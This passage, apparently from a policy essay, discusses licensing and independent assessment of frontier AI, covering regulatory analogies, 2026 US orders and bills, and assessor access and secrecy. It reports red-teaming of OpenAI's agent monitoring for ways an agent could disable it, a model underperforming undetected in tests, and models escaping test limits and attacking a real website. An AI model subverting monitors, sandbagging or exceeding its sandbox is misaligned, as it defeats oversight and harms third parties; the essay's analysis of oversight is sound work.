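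The operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC may renew it. Inspectors are based at the plant, and the NRC can order a shutdown. The operator may make small changes without approval, but needs a licence amendment for a change that would, for example, more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident.

For AI, the construction permit would correspond to a licence to train a model, and the operating licence to a licence to deploy it. The rule on changes suggests how to handle updates without a full review of each one. But AI lacks the engineering basis that lets NRC reviewers calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump fails. Nobody can yet calculate how a model will behave when a user finds a new way round its safeguards.

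Medicines regulators rely more on trials, which makes them a closer match. In the United States, a drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it on people. The company may start 30 days later unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. Trials usually go through three phases, from small safety studies to large comparisons with a placebo or an existing treatment.

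The company then needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug for a stated use, and at this stage it cannot go ahead if the FDA does not respond. FDA staff examine the trial data, may reanalyse it and can inspect the factories and trial sites. If they approve the drug, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can demand more studies or withdraw its approval.

A regulator can license a product without running every test itself. Drug companies pay for and conduct most trials, while the FDA decides what the trials must show and whether they have shown it. AI models, like drugs, can also be given to a few people before many. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, and by June it had added another 150 organisations, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Anthropic chose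 the partners and the pace itself, whereas a drug company needs the regulator's approval to sell to the public.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries to find out when the state does the assessing. It concludes that public bodies should be directly involved when the risk is high, the information is sensitive and safety claims are expensive to verify. For advanced AI, this means the state should take part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance, security and tests that only query the model. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

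The case studies describe how industries divide the work of safety assessment, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of accident rates. The division also varies. In aviation, for example, the American regulator delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. But a regulator that leaves testing to others can still make the approval decision itself, as the FDA does.

### Proposals for frontier AI

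Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their reasons were much the same as Schuett's for internal audit, including the unpredictability of dangerous capabilities. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcing the standards. One option for enforcement was licensing, which they thought could be excessive for most AI but might be justified for models that posed severe risks to public safety.

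Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more detailed scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). It sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence:

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Authorities approve a safety case and independent audits |
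| Strong in all three | Authorities approve a safety and security plan | Authorities approve a stricter safety case, which includes an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above a cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

This scheme is close to an independence ladder, since the state's role grows with capability. It also combines registration, licensing and prohibition. Its main difficulty is the word "strong", because a small difference in judgment about a model's autonomy could decide whether its developer must register or ask permission.

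*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, includes licensing in a plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Operators of large data centres would need a licence, as would developers who want to train powerful models or put an approved model to a substantially new use. Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing as a way to let safe models through, whereas in *A Narrow Path* it also helps to enforce a ban.

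#### The ARI blueprint

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that would not require a licence but would give the state most of the powers that licensing would. It covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have started or finished training a model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Each would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. The blueprint counts a developer's internal use of a model as deployment.

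Government examiners would check whether a company follows its own framework (compliance assurance) and whether that framework is good enough (adequacy assurance). Private verifiers could eventually take over much of the compliance work, but ARI would never let the government delegate the judgment on adequacy, so a company could not pass by following a weak policy.

ARI's plan has no general requirement for models to be approved. But each framework must state the conditions for stopping development or deployment, and if the parties dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, work should halt until they resolve the dispute. For a disputed model, this would have much the same effect as a licensing requirement.

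#### The companies' proposals

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, covers developers that exceed a threshold for computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, and offers several options instead of one design.

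In the main option, an agency reviews reports from the developer and an independent evaluator for four violations: missing required documents, an evaluator that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, an evaluator that had too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator of a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. If it finds a violation, the agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. This is closer to a power of recall than to licensing, since a developer that meets the requirements can deploy a model without waiting for approval.

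OpenAI also published a federal blueprint. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) considers the blueprint's most important requirements to be evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on government procurement, but objects that they all rely on methods that do not yet exist. The objection applies even more strongly to licensing, because a regulator without an agreed test would have to approve or refuse models on instinct.

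Google has also published a blueprint, according to ARI. King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business. An AI body would have similar power only if Congress made membership compulsory.

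### The United States in 2026

The United States has no licensing law for frontier AI, but its government has stopped the release of at least one model.

President Trump cancelled a ceremony to sign an executive order on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version without a ceremony. The final order gives the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to EY's *Executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"* (2026).

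The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government has not published that framework.

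Section 3(c) says nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. EY's lawyers and analysts thought that compulsory preclearance would probably need an act of Congress, unless it were a condition of selling to the government.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this a de facto licensing regime, imposed without due process under powers not designed for AI. Section 3(c) did not prevent this because it limits only what the order itself authorises.

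The Fable 5 decision was technically a recall, since the model was already public. It becomes licensing if developers conclude that they should get the government's agreement before releasing a model, and there are signs that they have. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The same month, Sen. Mark Warner's office complained in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) about haphazard responses to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is hard to establish how often the government has intervened, because its threshold is classified and companies that depend on officials' goodwill have little reason to complain in public.

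In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described Senate talks about a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards and to let states go further. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to make government reviews mandatory.

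#### After the November elections

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and members have put forward stronger bills since the elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over release |
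|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

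Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does, and they consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. That act would have officials test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research. A licence that applies only to release would leave internal deployment, the pace of capability growth and the oversight of research to the company.

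The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

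Congress had passed none of these bills by 4 December. Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower aim than that of the three bills above.

### The argument for licensing

The case for licensing starts from the premise that a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe. The developers of these models accept this, as their own capability thresholds show.

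A second premise is that action after release would come too late. Fines and lawsuits work when a company can pay for the damage, and a recall works when it can switch the model off before much has happened. How much a licence adds depends on how much harm a recall would fail to prevent. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, and r the share of that harm that happens before a recall takes effect. Let m be the share of dangerous models that the licensing authority approves by mistake, and D the average cost per model of delays and wrongful refusals. Licensing is then better than relying on recall if:

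p × r × H × (1 − m) > D

Suppose that p is 1%, H is $500 billion and m is 40%. If a recall would prevent nine-tenths of the harm (r = 0.1), a licence is worthwhile as long as delays and wrongful refusals cost no more than $300 million per model. If a recall would prevent none of it (r = 1), the limit is $3 billion. The numbers are invented, but they show why licensing makes more sense for model weights that thousands of people can download, which a company can't recall, than for a chatbot on its own servers, which it can switch off in minutes.

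The argument also assumes that only the state can reliably stop a dangerous release. A company can abolish an internal veto, most outside auditors can only advise, and voluntary accords bind only the companies that sign them. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to one that does not, whereas licensing applies to both. The assumption is fairly secure, although companies sometimes stop without being forced to, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

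It is less certain that a public authority would judge well. If it approved 90% of dangerous models instead of 40%, the licence in the example would be worth at most $500 million, even if a recall would achieve nothing. A licence from an incompetent authority may be worth even less, because the authority's approval, like an auditor's, can give false reassurance.

Finally, licensing is justified only if it does something that milder powers can't. Mandatory access combined with an emergency halt would let officials test every model and stop the bad ones without holding up the rest. A licence, like an internal veto, changes the default, so that a model waits when the evidence is unclear instead of going ahead. For most models, access and a halt would probably provide most of the protection with less burden. The case for a full licence is strongest where a mistake would be very large and impossible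 to reverse.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The case for requiring a licence before release is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but a licence has almost no effect on them afterwards. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and run it on their own computers, and the licensing authority can't inspect them all. The developer also loses the control it needs to meet conditions such as monitoring users or reporting misuse. A licence for an open-weight model therefore has to cover everything that people might later turn the model into, which is much harder to assess than a service behind a filter.

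Licensing is harder to apply to foreign developers. A government can require a licence from anyone who sells a model within its borders, and can forbid local cloud companies to host unlicensed ones. Aguirre's scheme works partly in this way, since it requires approval from national authorities wherever people can use the model. But an American licence requirement can't stop a laboratory in China from training a model or publishing its weights, and criminals who want those weights will use them with or without approval.

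This lowers the value of licensing without removing it. If a foreign model with the same dangerous capability is already available, refusing to license a domestic one prevents little harm and mainly hurts the domestic developer. If the foreign model is six months behind, a refusal delays access to the capability by up to six months. The benefit depends on how people use that time, and they can do a lot to prepare for cyberattacks. The June order lets the government and developers choose trusted partners, including those who protect critical infrastructure, for early access to covered models, so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Six months is less useful against biological weapons if new vaccines and stockpiles take years.

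International agreement would help more, and Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* both call for it. Nuclear power offers a partial model. Each country licenses its own plants, and international inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons. AI would be harder to inspect because copies of a file are harder to count than fuel rods.

### Misuse by the state

A government that can refuse permission can punish companies it dislikes. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic, O'Brien reports. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. The government acted against Fable 5 ten days after the signing. Officials cited a security vulnerability, so the timing does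 not prove a political motive, but without published criteria outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

The episode also weakens the argument that refusing to pass a licensing law protects companies from this, because the government acted without one. A statute could require the government to publish its criteria, apply them to every developer, give reasons for its decision and defend it in court, none of which the present arrangement guarantees. But a licence adds another danger, because a hostile official could block a model without issuing an order, simply by not processing the application. Officials might also approve a dangerous model because the military wants it, or set requirements that only established firms can afford to meet.

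Anthropic's June framework suggests several limits on an agency's power. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it, and might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. ARI would let named senior officials issue an emergency order that takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

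Such limits can be too strict. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

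Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company would revise the draft's language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

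ARI's order comes before the court's ruling, so if judges take two weeks, an innocent developer may lose two weeks of sales. Anthropic's order comes after the ruling, so the same delay may leave the public exposed to a dangerous model.

A licensing law faces a similar choice over what happens when officials miss their deadline. If the model is approved automatically, the licence is in effect a notification with a waiting period, like the FDA's 30 days before a drug trial. If it is refused automatically, officials can block a company by doing nothing. The law could also keep the model on hold but let the developer ask a court to order a decision, with written reasons, by a fixed date. The judge would only have to decide whether the authority had done its job, not whether the model was safe.

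## Whether outside assessors are competent and can be given secrets

Auditors and licensing authorities have to judge models they did not build. Critics object that these outsiders know too little to find the faults that matter, and also that telling them more is dangerous. These objections are in tension, because the obvious remedy for outsiders' ignorance is the access that critics consider dangerous.

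### The competence objection

As an argument, the competence objection runs:

1. The people who understand a frontier model best work for its developer.
2. Assessors find faults mainly through that kind of understanding.
3. The more independent an assessor is, the less of it they have.
4. So greater independence means weaker detection.

Developers employ most of the experts, partly because they can pay so much. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had a budget of roughly £66 million a year and advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service. That summer, Meta offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. In 2024 Congress set aside at most $10 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the AI Safety Institute. Both bodies have nevertheless found faults that developers then corrected, working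 under voluntary agreements like those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Non-profit evaluators also use small teams to examine companies with thousands of employees. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks on its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people to OpenAI for four months.

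The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people are both skilled at drawing out a model's capabilities and deeply knowledgeable about a field such as biology. But it adds that outsiders may know more than developers about highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data. A government weapons scientist, for example, may know little about how a model works but still be the best person to judge whether its answers would help someone build a weapon.

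The premise that detecting problems depends mainly on inside knowledge is weaker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as programming errors, biased scoring or results that change with the wording of a prompt. Insiders missed these problems despite knowing the model better.

### Two outsiders at OpenAI

The best counter-evidence comes from the summer of 2026. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describe three weeks they spent testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI let them read its internal code, documentation and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity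 the system covered, and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it.

They found several previously unknown weaknesses and reported their results in a 61-page document for OpenAI's research and security staff. OpenAI has since said it fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

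Rein had earlier spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, as METR (2026) reported in March. He found several new vulnerabilities there too, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

So outsiders can, within weeks, find faults that a frontier developer's own staff have missed. Neither exercise shows what share of the existing faults the outsiders found. To measure that, someone would have to plant known faults and count how many the assessors caught. Both companies invited the testers in and made staff available to them, so the results provide little evidence of how well an assessor would do with an uncooperative developer.

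I think these cases mostly undermine the premise that independence reduces understanding. Some of what insiders know is local, such as where the logs are and which monitor covers which system, and an outsider can learn a good deal of it from code and interviews. Reading OpenAI's code doesn't give a METR researcher a stake in OpenAI's sales. Other knowledge comes from working across companies. Rein has attacked the monitoring systems of two rivals, which few employees of either can have done. (That one person did both is also a sign of how small the field is, and anything he tends to overlook he may have overlooked twice.)

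The objection now holds only where independence also cuts off assessors' access, which makes them worse at detecting problems. But access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

### Consortia and secondments

No existing evaluator is expert in all of biology, cybersecurity, alignment and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia, in which a lead auditor hires specialists and combines their findings. Developers have begun to work with several assessors, but without a lead auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour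 in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

This brings in more kinds of skill than any one of the four has. But OpenAI agrees a remit with each of them separately, so some dangers may not be covered by any remit. The four also do different kinds of work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

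Secondments, in which people work temporarily inside another organisation, can also spread knowledge. An evaluator who spends months at a developer learns how it trains and monitors models, and can use some of that knowledge when assessing the next company. Staff on loan from developers would give government institutes skills they struggle to afford. An engineer on loan from Google shouldn't assess Google's models, but could help the institute design tests or train its staff.

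### AI-assisted auditing

AI could do more than either to make up for small teams, because much of an audit is reading. A developer's logs may contain millions of records, too many for six people to read, but a model can search them. METR's work at Anthropic already relied on AI to some extent. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies measure use of a model, and that METR used most of them for data analysis. So METR probably used Anthropic's models to help analyse evidence about the company's own models.

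This is risky even if the model is honest, because it may not recognise a fault that it shares with the model under assessment. A dishonest model could leave incriminating records out of its summary. Astra's underperformance in OpenAI's tests went undetected, so an auditor can't assume that they would notice poor work.

Using a rival's model for the audit would have limited benefit, because frontier models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. It would also send the developer's confidential records to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on the developer's premises would avoid that disclosure. The open-weight model would be weaker, but its mistakes may differ more from those of the audited model.

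People can also check a sample of the AI's work. Suppose a model searches 10,000 records and marks them all as harmless. If auditors read 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% contain a fault (3 / 300, by the rule of three). This is good evidence against common faults, but there could still be about 100 faulty records, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophic failure.

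### The secrecy objection

The secrecy objection is that every assessor with deep access is another way for information to leak. The harm depends on what leaks. If trade secrets leak, the developer loses money and its rivals may build dangerous models sooner. If the weights leak, anyone who obtains them can run the model without its safeguards. If details of a weapon or of a way around the safeguards leak, attackers can use them at once.

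Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another, and that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave much of this to the developer's discretion. In its account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. They disclose only the necessary information, and assessors must show they can protect sensitive material before receiving it.

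AI companies' reluctance to share secrets with outside assessors isn't only self-interest. A small non-profit probably can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service as well as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can. A reviewer who only checks the reasoning in a safety case doesn't need the model's weights, so a right to see everything would expose the weights for no benefit.

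Outside testing has gone wrong, too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside assessors. The UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off some safeguards, had 19 such incidents, two involving an OpenAI model. The institute noticed three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, a security firm, a configuration error let a model reach the internet and break into a real website, which it apparently treated as part of the exercise. These incidents are good reasons to demand better containment from assessors, but they give little reason to prefer internal testing, since OpenAI's own tests led to the attack on Hugging Face.

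The Forum's position lets the company under examination decide what "minimum necessary" means. This is a problem because a developer hiding a fault would make the same request as one protecting a secret, and the assessor often can't tell them apart without seeing the material. It seems reasonable to let developers choose how to protect information, but not to let them decide whether an assessor sees it.

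### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Much of the argument about secrecy is about how much of a model's inner workings an assessor can see. Evaluators usually distinguish three types of access, though they define them slightly differently.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What it can reveal | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Dangerous answers and weak refusals | Little, unless the developer has turned off safeguards |
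| Grey-box | Examine some internals and remove safeguards | Deliberate underperformance, and how much safety depends on filters | Safety methods and some technical secrets |
| White-box | Examine the weights and internal activity in full, and retrain the model | Capabilities and tendencies that ordinary testing does not bring out | The weights themselves, if the assessor can copy them |

The AI Assurance Levels call for black-box access at the lowest level and white-box access at the third. But even white-box access helps little if assessors get it only for the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluations and would gain from a rule requiring them, but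 its account fits the order of events.

### Ways to protect what assessors see

Assessors can have white-box access without the weights leaving the building if they work on the developer's premises, using laptops that the developer issues and monitors. But the developer may then see which files they open and which tests they run, and could use this to prepare its answers or train the next model to pass those tests.

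The idea of a clean team comes from company mergers. Before a deal closes, a small group may read both firms' confidential data, often in an isolated digital "clean room", but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. In an AI audit, two or three people could read the training secrets under a strict non-disclosure agreement and tell colleagues only what the secrets imply for safety. A developer can also divide the material so that no auditor sees all of it. That limits the damage from one leak, but may leave no auditor able to see how the parts fit together.

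A secure enclave uses hardware to keep a computation private. The developer puts in the model and the assessor puts in the tests, and neither can read the other's material. The hardware runs the tests and releases only the results both agreed to share. This protects the assessor as well as the developer, since a company can't train a model to pass tests it has never seen. OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. But Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems not in production. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation, where the assessor doesn't know in advance what to ask for.

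Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could read material too sensitive to share and report only its analysis. The risks of AI-assisted auditing would be greatest in this case, because no independent person would see the evidence.

For now, developers mainly use on-site work and redaction, and their terms differ widely. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Sam Altman had promised the same at OpenAI in September, but critics say the November pilots fall well short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says the same of its own pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes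 Anthropic's terms in more detail.

| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Company laptops, offices and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use; staff may talk to them as to colleagues | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; free discussion only with pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
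| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR called this a glaring omission. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Nightingale's researchers warned in December that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

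Anthropic and OpenAI have much the same secrets to protect. If Anthropic can safely let six outsiders talk to its staff like colleagues, OpenAI's restrictions are hard to justify on security grounds alone. There is no public evidence so far of a leak from Anthropic's assessors, though its openness may still prove reckless.

### What a public reader can conclude

Most people will see only the published version of an assessment. Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and believes that an assessor approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A favourable report should then raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe to 82% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)). The reader can still do this calculation if the evidence is redacted, but cannot check its assumptions. If the assessor actually approves 60% of unsafe models, the reader's confidence should rise only to 60%.

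The effect of a developer's veto over publication depends on whether the public knows which reviews took place. If the developer commissions two reviews in private and publishes only a favourable one, a reader should put the chance that the model is safe at 73%, instead of the 82% that a single favourable review would justify, assuming the two assessors' errors are uncorrelated. But if the public knows that a single review took place and no report appears, a reader who expects the developer to publish any favourable report should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 89%. Announcing each assessment in advance, as Apollo and Transluce did, is therefore an easy way to protect against suppression.

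It also helps if assessors disclose the terms they worked under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They also said they had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so readers know not to treat the review as a check on the underlying facts.

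METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a harder case. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

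METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also published an estimate, based on benchmark scores, that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can dispute that estimate, but for much of the rest they have to trust METR's judgment, which is reasonable only if they already think METR is competent and independent.

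The same project shows what readers can lose when only the developer has seen the full text. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. A doubling is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR, which had read both versions, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. The missing doubt seems unlikely to have helped a competitor much, and without an outside reader the public would not have known it was missing.

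Rules about which models an assessor may discuss can keep more from the public than redactions do. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can act on them, but the public will learn nothing from the pilot about internal-only models, which may be the most dangerous kind.

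A classified threshold, like the one under the June US executive order, gives the public even less information. If officials say that a model is covered, the public learns that it did well on some test of cyberattack skills, but not how well it did or how much harm it could do. If officials treat two companies' models differently, the public can't tell whether the models differed or officials changed the threshold.

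Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the whole test would help developers train models to pass it and might show attackers what to aim for. But the government could publish the kinds of harm it tests for and let security-cleared inspectors or judges see the rest. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the threshold document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the threshold, but a court could later use it to check that officials had applied the same threshold to every company.

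## Whether outside assessment is too slow

Even a competent assessor with full access needs time. An AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks, and the June executive order envisages up to 30 days of government access. Critics object that such reviews keep useful products from the people who need them and let less careful rivals take the lead. They also say AI changes so fast that a review is out of date by the time it ends.

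Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI development to slow down, but he has made points that support both objections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

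### How much changes during a review

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, double about every 3.6 months. Over t months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of:

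2^(t / 3.6)

| Length of review | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Two months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| One year | 10 | 3.2 |

If the best model has a horizon of 27 hours when a review starts, the best model would have a horizon of about 33 hours after 30 days, 40 hours after two months, and about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year. A year-long licensing process would end with a decision on a model far behind the frontier, while a model reviewed for 30 days would be only slightly behind.

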